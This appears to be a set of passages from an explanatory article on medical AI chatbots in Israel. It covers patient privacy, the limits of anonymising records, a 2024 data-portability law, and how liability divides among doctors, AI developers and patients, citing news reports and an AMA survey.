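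Removing a name does not always make a record anonymous. A rare syndrome with 50 known patients in Israel, combined with an age and a town, could identify one person. Someone who wants a blood test explained can reduce the risk by typing only the relevant values, age and sex instead of uploading the whole page. However, the chatbot then has less information about the patient.

Israel is also implementing a 2024 law to make medical information more portable, according to Mondaq, a website that publishes legal analysis. Portability can help a new doctor see a patient's complete history. It may also give patients fuller digital records to share with a chatbot, which would improve its answers but expose more information if the records leaked.

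Liability is clearest when a doctor makes the final decision. Under Assuta's plan, a doctor who approves an incorrect AI draft remains responsible for the patient's care. Doctors may also run a legal risk by avoiding AI. The Jerusalem Post's *Physicians who skip AI could face malpractice claims, health leaders say* reports this warning from a Lema'anchem conference, while Ynetnews' *Doctors who skip AI in imaging could face malpractice risk, expert warns* limits it to imaging. The imaging warning is more convincing because AI has performed well in large imaging studies, while there is much less evidence that doctors give worse care when they don't consult a general chatbot.

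Responsibility is harder to assign for the autonomous systems, since a doctor may have set the rules without seeing the individual case. The Innovation Authority says its trial should examine, among other issues, how to divide responsibility between professionals and AI. It also states that Israel, like most other countries, has no comprehensive framework for such systems. In the AMA survey of American doctors, 31% ranked clear liability rules first among seven regulatory changes that would increase their trust in AI, and these rules had the best average rank. Requirements to tell patients about AI use came last.

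When a patient stays home because of a chatbot's answer, there may be no doctor to hold responsible. To blame the company, the patient would have to show that the answer was faulty and that following it caused the harm. Chatbot companies also commonly warn users not to rely on their products for medical advice. If the patient does see a doctor and shows them the answer, a written suggestion to rule out a blood clot, like the one the athlete with rib pain received, could later become evidence that someone had raised the possibility. A doctor who rejects such a suggestion would be wise to record why.
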